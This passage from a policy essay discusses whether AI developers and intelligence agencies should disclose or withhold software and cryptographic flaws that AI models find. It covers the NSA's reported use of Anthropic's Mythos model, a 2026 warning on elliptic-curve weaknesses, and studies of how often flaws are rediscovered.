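Another argument for using flaws comes from computer scientists who wanted to protect encryption. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to build a standard connection for wiretaps into their local switches. The FBI later wanted similar access to internet services. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2014), in *Lawful Hacking*, proposed that police instead hack particular suspects' devices, using flaws that already exist.

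A built-in wiretap connection affects every user of a service, and a criminal or foreign spy who learns to operate it can listen to any of them. If police instead hack one phone under a court order, they read the messages on that phone without weakening anyone else's encryption. They use a flaw the software already has, so they don't have to add a new one.

The proposal by Bellovin and colleagues supports police hacking better than it supports keeping flaws secret. They wanted police, by default, to tell vendors about the flaws they used, and expected many exploits to keep working for a while because people install patches slowly. Their argument justifies keeping a flaw secret only if police would otherwise run out of usable flaws and persuade Congress to weaken encryption instead.

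Police are less likely to run out of software flaws to exploit now than in 2014, but a new law against strong encryption remains possible. Joshua Rudd, the nominee for NSA director, wrote in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that widespread encryption was a significant challenge for foreign intelligence. When Senator Wyden asked whether forcing manufacturers to build ways around encryption undermines users' security, Rudd did not say yes or no. He replied that encryption was essential to the NSA's defensive work and that he would study the matter.

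### Microsoft's early notices

Microsoft offers a precedent for telling intelligence agencies about software flaws early. In June 2013 Bloomberg reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the company gave the agencies information about bugs in its products before it released the fixes. The agencies could use the information to protect government computers or to break into those of terrorists and military rivals. Officials told Bloomberg that Microsoft didn't ask how the government used it and couldn't be told. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said the company shared it with several agencies to give the government "an early start" on assessing and reducing the risks.

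Both accounts could be true, since the same notice helps an agency defend one computer and attack another. But Microsoft, the maintainer, already knew of the bug and was working on a fix, so an agency could use the flaw only until its targets installed the update.

If an AI developer told the NSA about the flaw in the compression library before telling the volunteers, the agency could use the flaw for an indefinite period. The nearest equivalent to Microsoft's practice would be to send the NSA a copy of the report on the day the maintainer receives it. Even then, the agency would have two weeks or more to use the flaw, and the volunteers, unlike Microsoft, would have had no say in whether the NSA was told.

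### When the agency has the model

In 2026 the NSA gained a way to find flaws without such notices, Anthropic's Mythos model. Reports of how the agency has used it vary in strength. In April Axios could not establish what the NSA was using the model for. On 1 May *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) relayed a report that the agency was looking for flaws in Microsoft software and comparing the model with its other tools.

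The claims about attacks and about Anthropic engineers inside the agency come from a single Financial Times report in June. Ferreira and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* repeat the claims but don't confirm them. According to The Decoder's summary, the engineers adapt the model and support its use, but it is unclear whether they take part in live operations.

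Officials have confirmed some of this. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to a US official, the model found the flaws in a red-team exercise, an authorised practice attack. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. Together, the reports leave little doubt that the NSA has used Mythos. It probably also uses the model for spying, but the evidence for that is thinner.

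An agency that has the model has less need for a developer's list of flaws, partly because Anthropic looks for flaws in software that matters to the public, whereas the NSA wants flaws in whatever software its targets use.

The list would still save the agency some work. Searching millions of lines of code takes a lot of computing, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that intelligence agencies were acutely short of the most advanced chips because they had not set aside enough money for suitable facilities. Outside firms have also already checked thousands of Anthropic's findings. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, so the agency can't count on having the newest model.

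Anthropic's disclosures may also deprive the NSA of flaws it finds with Anthropic's own tool. Suppose the agency uses Mythos to find the flaw in the compression library in January 2027 and starts to build an operation around it. In February Anthropic's researchers, unaware of the operation, run the same model over the same code, find the same flaw and tell the volunteers, who publish a patch two weeks later.

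To stop Anthropic from reporting a flaw the NSA uses, the agency would have to ask the company to hold back the report, and each request would reveal which flaw it was using. It could hide the real request among many false ones, but that would delay repairs to software it had no interest in. It would do better to search where Anthropic doesn't, such as in a foreign ministry's custom software or a router whose maker has never authorised Anthropic to test it. The agency can therefore keep many of its most useful flaws even if Anthropic reports everything it finds.

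### Plentiful flaws and shared software

The value of keeping any one flaw also depends on how many others an agency has. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported in the spring that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 23,000 suspected flaws in six weeks, more than a quarter of which may be of high or critical severity.

Suppose an agency can get into one target through any of several flaws, and each flaw independently has a 30% chance of being patched within a year. The chance of losing all access in that year is 0.3ⁿ with n flaws, which is 30% with one, 9% with two and 2.7% with three. A second flaw is therefore worth a lot to the agency, but a tenth is worth almost nothing because the chance of losing all access is already close to zero.

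Mass disclosure makes each flaw more likely to be patched. If that chance rises to 90%, an agency with three flaws has a 73% chance of losing access, and would need about 35 flaws to make its access as secure as before. The percentages are invented, but they show that a large supply of flaws helps an agency only while it can find them faster than others repair them. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, so for now the agency probably has the advantage in most software.

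The essay *Cybersecurity after Mythos* suggests that each further flaw in well-tested code may be harder to find than the one before. If so, the few flaws left in a well-defended phone or browser would be very valuable to a spy agency, but Americans and their allies also use those products every day.

Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command, expected the arrival of Mythos to force "a real equity conversation", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). She said that if the United States exploits something in an adversary's network, it must also be able to defend its own critical infrastructure against the same thing. An agency can quietly protect a few government systems from a flaw in a compression library, but it can't protect every hospital that uses the library unless the volunteers who maintain it release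 a patch.

Aitel and Tait agreed that a flaw can be too dangerous to keep, and gave the example of one in software that Americans use often and adversaries rarely do. The case for keeping a flaw is strongest when mainly adversaries use the software, as with a program that only a hostile army runs. Few of the flaws that AI developers now report are of this kind, because the developers concentrate on open-source code that people use everywhere. Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* objects that Aitel and Tait still gave too little weight to everyone outside the intelligence agencies. That objection seems right for widely used open-source code.

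### A supplier's conflict of interest

A developer that sells to intelligence agencies has its own reasons to help them keep flaws. It wants to renew its contracts, and its staff may come to share the agencies' priorities. It may also need the government's goodwill to release its next product. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the NSA examines them more closely than the public knows.

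Anthropic has shown that it can refuse the government. It would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a new contract leaves out the "any lawful use" wording the Pentagon had demanded and will bar use of the model on Americans' data. Neither term covers who is told about a flaw that an agency finds with the model, or whether the agency may ask Anthropic to delay reporting a flaw that the company finds.

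A quiet delay would also be much harder to detect than a public quarrel, because nobody outside Anthropic would notice if a dozen of its thousands of reports were missing. The company could keep its engineers at the NSA away from the staff who handle disclosure, and show an independent reviewer with a security clearance a log of every government request for a delay. If Anthropic also entered each flaw in its public ledger of hashes on the day it was confirmed, the reviewer could later check how long the company had waited before telling the maintainer.

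## The case for withholding a flaw that cannot be patched quickly

A developer may also withhold a flaw to protect the people it endangers, rather than to spy. A publication deadline pushes maintainers to write a patch, but it protects users only if someone can write the patch and most users can install it before attackers learn to exploit the flaw. The volunteers behind the compression library need about two weeks, and PHP's maintainers took ten. If a repair will take five years, publishing the flaw after 45 days gives attackers nearly five years to exploit it.

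### Repairs that take years

Some machines cannot receive updates. Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a compression library that volunteers maintain. The library is used in phones and servers, but it is also in the permanent memory of 40,000 hospital pumps, and hospitals replace 10,000 of them a year. Even if the volunteers patch the library immediately, the last pumps will stay vulnerable for about four years. The developer should still tell the volunteers and the pumps' manufacturer at once, because phones and servers need the patch and the manufacturer can advise hospitals to take the pumps off their networks. But the developer could reasonably keep its working exploit secret for much longer than the usual 30 days after a patch.

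A weakness in cryptography is harder to handle, because there may be no maintainer who can fix it. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key, and lets a website prove its identity. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. If somebody finds a much faster way to solve one of these problems, every program that depends on it becomes weaker, even if the program's code contains no mistakes. Cryptographers then have to agree on different mathematics, and everyone has to switch to it.

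In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin, one of the computer scientists who proposed lawful hacking, describes how slowly encryption algorithms are replaced. In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it advised those who had not yet moved to save their money and prepare for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand even large quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, released the first post-quantum standards in 2024. Federal agencies had until 2035 to finish the switch, but a 2026 executive order moved the deadline up to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

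Publishing an attack on encryption can also do harm that a later fix cannot undo. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them once it learns how to break the encryption. Switching to new encryption won't protect messages that have already been recorded. The longer the method stays secret, the more of those recordings will be out of date by the time anyone can read them.

A developer with such a finding can say nothing, warn of the flaw without revealing the method, or publish everything. The table compares these options using invented timelines, in months. Exposure is the time between the first possible attack and the switch to new cryptography.

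| | Silence | Warning only | Full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until most systems switch | 48 | 24 | 18 |
| Time until attackers can use the weakness | 36 | 24 | 3 |
| Exposure | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Exposure if a rival finds the weakness in 6 months anyway | 42 | 18 | 15 |

With these numbers, a warning that withholds the method works best, because it prompts defenders to act sooner while giving attackers only a hint. But if a rival is about to find the weakness anyway, withholding the method gains almost nothing, and full publication does slightly better. Silence is a poor choice in both cases, though it is better than immediately publishing a weakness that nobody else would find for years.

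### The warning of 2 December

The AI companies' private talks with the NSA about mathematics that might break encryption led to a public warning on 2 December 2026. The NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It disclosed that AI companies had reported recent discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agency wrote that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

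On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement. After consulting the companies, they judged that the recent discoveries did not put most users of the affected cryptography in danger straight away. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two documents.

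Both could be accurate, because the NSA's notice was for people who guard secrets for a very long time. Bellovin points out that the agency wants to protect some information for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't much mind if someone reads his shopping history by then. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests another explanation, which is that the attack might be barely practical, so that few organisations could afford it now but more could if it improved.

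Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's call that day (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Cloudflare, another of the eight, had received a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that it was a big deal but that he couldn't give all the details yet. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk.

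Speculation soon focused on P-256, one of the most common elliptic curves on the web. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) found the NSA's advice surprising because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. He added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, a remark that int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes. Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people.

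Cryptographers call a system broken once anyone finds an attack that takes clearly fewer steps than its designers promised. The best known attack on P-256 was supposed to take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 11 trillion years to complete it. An attack of 2¹¹⁰ steps would count as a break, but would still take the same machine about 41 million years. An attack of 2⁸⁰ steps would take it about two weeks. The public doesn't know where on this scale the new discoveries lie, or even whether they concern P-256.

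Investors reacted before they knew the answer. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that the currency had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December. The Rupture Brief puts the price at about $59,600 at the close on Tuesday, the day before the warning, and about $43,200 on Saturday afternoon, a fall of more than 25%.

The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat. His account is useful confirmation from outside the United States, although the centre is part of GCHQ and learned of the discovery from the NSA.

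### What the companies disclosed

On Saturday 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government's warning referred to their findings. The table shows what they revealed in the joint statement, as published by Anthropic (2026), and what they left out.

| Subject | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The findings | Researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography | Which algorithms; whether the companies found the same weakness |
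| Discovery | It happened "in recent months", during tests of unreleased models | Methods and exact dates |
| Severity | No immediate threat to the public; NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | What an attack would cost |
| The government's role | The companies reported promptly and consulted officials closely "on what to disclose and when" | What officials asked for; who had the final say |
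| Next steps | Both companies will switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner | When, if ever, they will publish the rest |

The companies also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. They said they tested models on cryptography to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time to act.

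Consultation could mean anything from telling the government as a courtesy to giving it a veto. Without dates, outsiders also can't check whether the companies reported promptly, or work out how long the NSA knew about the weaknesses before it warned anyone. By 6 December, the public had still not been officially told the name of any affected algorithm.

### Two findings that became public

Anthropic had published another result about cryptography on 30 November, two days before the government's warning. Its papers concern lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. NIST based two of its post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make the cryptography efficient but might also help an attacker. Anthropic's models found a new way to exploit those patterns with a quantum computer.

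The attack matters because the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, where n is the size of each structured piece of the lattice. If breaking a system takes about 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The new attack's steps grow roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. If that multiple is one, the same doubling raises the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. These figures show rates of growth, not the real number of steps in an attack, because they leave out other factors that are enormous here. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more pieces, so the slower growth does not directly weaken them.

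Outside cryptographers checked the result before the public saw it. Anthropic shared it on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later, on the same day as the papers. The group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. It expected the attack to improve, but still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

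Google DeepMind also made its work on RSA public, announcing in early November that AI agents guided by human experts had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one weakness bypasses older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Keys of that length are outdated. The NSA's December guidance, as Valsorda quotes it, sets 3072 bits as the base size for new RSA root keys and allows 2048 only for some old equipment.

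The likely harm of publication explains most of the difference. Nobody can carry out the lattice attack, and knowing about it helps engineers who are still installing the new standards, who can, for instance, choose larger keys. People who still use 1024-bit RSA have had better options for years. The weaknesses behind the December warning affect widely used cryptography that most users have not finished replacing. On that basis, the companies were right to treat these weaknesses differently from the others.

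Another, less flattering explanation is that a company gains prestige from publishing an impressive theorem that harms nobody, but may withhold a dangerous one because officials asked it to. Those officials might want to protect the public or to have time to read foreign messages, and the public record is consistent with either motive.

### Severity that outsiders cannot check

Withholding the method makes it hard for others to judge how serious a weakness is. Experts who read the NSA's technical advisory on 2 December reached different conclusions. Valsorda noticed that the agency told operators to look for any elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but still accepted RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Bellovin drew a similar but more cautious conclusion, and guessed that AI had made no progress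 on factoring.

Ryan Hurst, who writes about web security, was less convinced. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he points out that earlier NSA guidance recommended the same options, P-384 and RSA keys of 3072 bits or more, so the agency would probably have listed them again even if nobody had found a new attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi made much the same point, according to int08h. The public wording therefore can't settle whether anyone has found such an attack.

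This uncertainty caused practical problems. Prince told people to distrust RSA, while the NSA allowed it as a temporary measure. An operator who followed Prince might waste effort replacing RSA certificates before dealing with weaker curves. Otto's report on 2 December linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, but the companies later said the two were unrelated. A reader could have concluded that the new standards were the ones at risk and put off the switch that the NSA was urging.

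The best reply is that most operators need instructions more than proof. Hurst says people don't have to settle his disagreement with Valsorda to know what to do, since both favour moving to post-quantum cryptography quickly. He is right about the general direction, but operators also have to set priorities. A hospital with two engineers needs to know roughly what an attack costs to decide whether to replace its encryption this winter or fix its ordinary software flaws first. The companies could publish a range of cost estimates without revealing the method.

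### Who learns late

Cloudflare and the British authorities received briefings. The joint statement mentions reports only to the US government, so a bank in São Paulo or a ministry in Nairobi may have learned of the problem from the news. The weaknesses are in mathematics that the whole world uses, so such institutions had as much at stake as the companies that heard first. The companies have kept the dates secret, so outsiders can't tell how long the head start was.

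A defender of the companies could reply that a small firm can do little with early notice, because it usually waits for its suppliers to change their products, and it is the suppliers who need the time. Google's response supports this. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would reject certificates issued by authorities that use P-256 keys. Certificate authorities are organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) reports that about one in four unexpired certificates depends on a P-256 authority. Hurst expects the authorities and hosting companies to make the change, usually at an ordinary renewal, without most website owners noticing.

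Chrome's deadline also weakens the claim that cryptography takes decades to replace. Google gave the web less than four months to change one important use of P-256, which was possible because nearly all the affected certificates will expire by then anyway. Private networks, long-lived equipment and recorded messages are much harder to deal with. A developer that wants to withhold details should therefore say which systems it is waiting for, since a good reason to wait for satellites may not apply to websites.

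Small firms would still benefit from hearing about a flaw at the same time as large ones, even if they could do little immediately. If a regional hosting company learns later that it needs new equipment, larger customers may already have bought the available stock.

### Clues for attackers, and for traders

A warning can also help attackers. Valsorda published his analysis within hours of the NSA's notice. He inferred the probable target, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers, from a list of algorithms and the fact that AI companies had made the discoveries. If he is right, a foreign laboratory with a strong model can use the same clues to choose where to search. It also knows that the search can succeed, which matters in mathematics because people can spend years on a problem that has no solution.

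Leaks gave outsiders more clues. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. The passage int08h quoted lists factoring and discrete logarithms, the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on, among the areas of concern. Three days later, Schneier's source named the elliptic curve P-256. As far as anyone knows, the government and the companies have kept the method secret, but within days outsiders had a plausible idea of where to look.

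Saying nothing would have given attackers less information, but it would also have left defenders on a timetable that ended in 2030 or later. The British and American authorities were aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The NSA's warning had to list the algorithms to replace to be useful, so it unavoidably gave attackers some information. Once the list was out, officials gained little by refusing to say which entries were new. Attackers could narrow the list down by testing each algorithm, but small operators lacked the means to do the same.

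People who know about a secret weakness can also make money from it. Someone who borrowed and sold 1,000 bitcoin at Tuesday's closing price, then bought them back on Saturday afternoon, would have made about $16 million before costs. The companies' own statement also moved the price of bitcoin, which rose by about 3% within three minutes and lost the gain later that day.

No public evidence shows that anyone traded on advance knowledge. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for almost 17 years moved their coins to more secure addresses on 3 December, but they did so hours after the public warning, which gave them an obvious innocent reason to act.

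Full publication would not remove the temptation to trade on the news, since the researchers would still know first. But the risk grows with the number of people told and the time they have to wait. Every organisation that receives a briefing should record who knows and when they were told, and forbid them to trade in anything the news might affect. The records could go to financial regulators once the flaw is public.

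### Goldwasser's distinction

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, defended temporary secrecy the day before the companies' joint statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts caution in disclosing a discovery when people need time to work out what it means and protect the systems it affects. She opposes slowing legitimate research, because rivals will make similar discoveries anyway and because cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving open attempts to break it.

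Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's article in support of their testing. The Rupture Brief objected that the companies were using an argument for open research to defend findings they kept from outside view. The objection is only partly fair, since Goldwasser explicitly supports responsible disclosure and closer coordination with national security agencies. But her reasoning limits how long a company can justify its silence. If mathematical discoveries can't be kept within a country or a few laboratories, as she argues, then secrecy protects the public only until someone else makes the same discovery, and the company needs to use all of that time for repairs.

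Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as the article discloses. This interest might incline her towards more spending on cryptography but gives her no obvious reason to favour secrecy. Her practical advice is also sensible whatever weaknesses are found. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she recommends combining methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery does not defeat them all, and designing systems so that their owners can change methods easily. CIRG gives similar advice. When an algorithm is easier to replace, a developer can justify less delay before publishing a flaw in it.

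### Conditions for keeping the details secret

A developer that withholds a finding for safety reasons should meet three conditions that together would make it hard for a temporary delay to become permanent.

A developer that withholds a flaw should publicly name the kind of system at risk, the work that has to happen before publication and who is doing it. Saying only that publication could be dangerous would justify hiding almost anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly met this condition. They explained that the weaknesses affect cryptography that protects the internet and that the remedy is to move to post-quantum standards, but they didn't say which systems had to move before they could publish more.

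The developer should also set an end date for withholding, though different facts can have different dates. Anthropic and OpenAI could name the affected algorithms and give a rough cost of attack by 15 March 2027, when Chrome's change takes effect. They could decide about the method by 30 June, when they expect to have switched their own systems. Recorded messages might justify keeping the method secret for longer, but the companies should then give a new date and a new reason. If someone else publishes the weakness or starts to use it, the companies should immediately release whatever defenders need.

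Finally, someone outside the company and the intelligence agencies should review the decision. The NSA and GCHQ have the expertise to judge a weakness in cryptography, but both might want to exploit it. The NSA sought a standing committee in the 1980s to review academic papers on cryptography before publication, according to int08h. An independent panel would be more credible, and CIRG showed with the lattice papers that outside cryptographers can assess a finding in two weeks without leaking it before the announcement. A panel reviewing a more dangerous result would need secure facilities, members from several countries and a ban on trading by its members.

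Reviewers could publish a short opinion on how serious the weakness is and whether the delay is still reasonable, without describing the attack. CIRG also asks AI companies to report which systems their models tried and failed to break, and how much effort went into the attempts. Such reports would help operators choose a replacement. The panel should see the dates that Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld, so it can check how promptly they told the government and how long the government waited to warn everyone else. When a delay's end date arrives, the company should have to publish unless the panel has agreed to extend the delay.

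## Will someone else find the same flaw soon?

Anyone who delays telling a maintainer about a flaw risks someone hostile finding it in the meantime. Security researchers call a second, independent find a rediscovery, or a collision. An intelligence agency that keeps the flaw in the compression library secret risks a rival finding it. A company takes the same risk when it withholds a weakness in encryption until people have switched to something else, or when it has a backlog of unreported flaws, even though it never chose to keep those secret.

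It matters who rediscovers the flaw. If a friendly researcher finds and reports it, the volunteers write a patch, and only an agency that was using the flaw loses anything. If a criminal finds it, users are in danger and don't know it. Any published rate of rediscovery probably leaves out most attackers' finds, because attackers keep quiet, while friendly researchers file reports that people can count.

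### Two studies from 2017

The best evidence from before AI models were used to find flaws comes from two American studies. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold. In a typical (median) year, outsiders found and publicly disclosed 5.76% of the flaws that the exploits relied on. The figure was 0.87% for a typical 90-day period and about 40% for the whole 14 years.

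Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. They based this on the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were clearly either still secret or public. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half.

The 6.9-year average and the 5.7% yearly rate don't fit together well. The average comes from a model in which the risk stays constant, and under that model about 13.5% of exploits would become public each year, more than twice the reported rate. Part of the gap probably comes from the samples, because the yearly rate includes exploits whose status was uncertain and others that programmers had disabled by chance while rewriting code. The yearly rate is also a median, so a few years with many discoveries barely affect it. Citing 5.7% makes the case for keeping flaws secret look stronger than the 13.5% implied by the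 same report's average would.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two different parties reported the same serious flaw to the people responsible for the software. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android phones. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL (two of 57 flaws), but OpenSSL's records were incomplete. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, and the project credited only one of them.

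Those figures correct the paper's first version, which covered more than 4,300 flaws and gave a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20% within a year, as Naked Security reported at the time. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that Google's automatic testing system had created many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome, and that others came from one person reporting the same bug twice. They also withdrew a suggestion about the NSA, that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws the US government was keeping and other people had rediscovered. Nobody outside the government knows enough about the flaws it keeps to make that estimate.

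### Why the two studies disagree

BUSBY wanted flaws that would reliably break into a target. About 60% of its exploits were for closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. People who report bugs in Chrome and Android often compete for rewards, and many use fuzzers, tools that feed a program junk data until it crashes. Many people searching the same popular code in the same way will find the same flaws. The share of duplicates also varies with severity. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that it saw duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level down.

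The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a collision only when a flaw became public, so their figures would miss a Russian agency that found the same flaw and used it quietly. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that public disclosure isn't quite what worries critics of government secrecy. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only until a patch came out, because few people report a flaw that is already fixed.

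In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said the average exploit lasts closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. If that is right and the risk of an exploit failing is constant over time, 63% of exploits would be useless within a year. Sellers have a reason to prefer short-lived exploits, since customers come back for replacements. One team told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its exploits to last about 18 months.

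The higher rediscovery rates are the better starting point for an AI developer. Anthropic's public findings are mostly in open-source code that many other people also search with automated tools, so they resemble the Chrome and Android bugs much more than they do BUSBY's collection.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that two skilled groups rarely find the same flaw. They also concluded that software may therefore contain so many flaws that fixing one gives users little protection, because an attacker can use another. This is a fair argument for keeping a flaw secret when groups rarely find the same ones, but when they often do, the same reasoning favours disclosure, because a patch is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker already has.

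### From a rate to a number of flaws

Suppose others rediscover each flaw at a constant rate, r, per year. The chance that somebody finds a given flaw within t years is then 1 − e^(−rt). An annual chance of 5.7% corresponds to an r of about 0.059. At that rate, a company that holds 1,000 flaws should expect others to find about 14 of them within 90 days and 57 within a year. If the annual chance is 20%, it should expect others to find about 54 within 90 days and 200 within a year.

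A 5.7% risk that someone else finds a flaw within a year may be tolerable for one valuable flaw. For a collection of 50, the chance that someone finds at least one in that time is about 95%.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 flaws and compares the result with what the studies observed over about three months.

| Data | Annual chance | Found in 90 days, by the formula | Found in about 90 days, at the observed rate |
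|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's exploits | 5.7% | 14 | 9 |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 28 | 95 |
| Android | 21.9% | 59 | 202 |

For Chrome and Android, the formula badly underestimates the early danger. More than 60% of the rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report. One likely reason is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. For example, 100 of the 1,000 flaws might be easy, with a 50% chance of rediscovery each month, and the other 900 hard, with a 0.5% chance. Others would then find about 55 flaws in the first month but only four or five in the twelfth, because the easy ones would be gone by then.

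Patches exaggerate this pattern, because a flaw that Google fixes in the second month can't receive a duplicate report in the sixth. Even so, a developer that takes a month to decide what to do with a new finding may be waiting through the month when someone else is most likely to find the same flaw.

### Several laboratories, similar models

Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery makes even less sense when the tools keep improving. Suppose a company finds 1,000 flaws with a model nobody else can match, and the annual chance of rediscovery is 5.7%. After four months a rival releases an equally good model, and the annual chance jumps to 60%. Others would find about 19 of the flaws in the first four months and about 450 in the next eight. The 60% is invented, but some jump is hard to avoid, because thousands of people may use a new model to search the same popular programs in its first week.

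Planning for about 57 flaws a year also means assuming that discoveries are independent. If they are, the number will nearly always fall between about 42 and 72. But suppose that each year there is a one in 14 chance that a rival runs a similar model over the same code and finds 800 of the 1,000 flaws. The average is still 57 a year, but in most years the rival finds none. In the year it finds 800, a company that had planned for about 57 would suddenly have 800 urgent reports to send.

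Laboratories have already collided on important findings. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in encryption separately, and more than one team found the PHP flaws.

### What Linux's maintainers see

The maintainers of Linux have seen different people find the same flaw often enough to change their rules. Under an earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, people were to report flaws privately unless they had good reason to think a flaw was already public or trivial to discover. The page's example of a trivial discovery was one made with a widely available scanning tool that anyone could run again.

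Under the newer rule, in the current Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI "must treat it as public", because the security team keeps receiving the same bug from several researchers at once, often on the same day. The finder should still not publish the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, but only mention that it is available.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May 2026 that a flood of AI reports had made Linux's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", with enormous duplication (GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026). People who report privately can't see what others have already sent. Torvalds also considers bugs found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports*).

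This is good evidence that collisions are now common in one of the most heavily searched programs in the world, but weaker evidence of how common, because neither Torvalds nor the security team gave a count. Some of the duplicates also concerned bugs that developers had fixed weeks earlier. The people who reported those had probably searched an old copy of the code, so their reports don't show that anyone else knew of the bugs while they were secret. Maintainers may also overestimate how common duplicates are, because they remember the ones that waste their time, while a unique AI finding looks like any other report.

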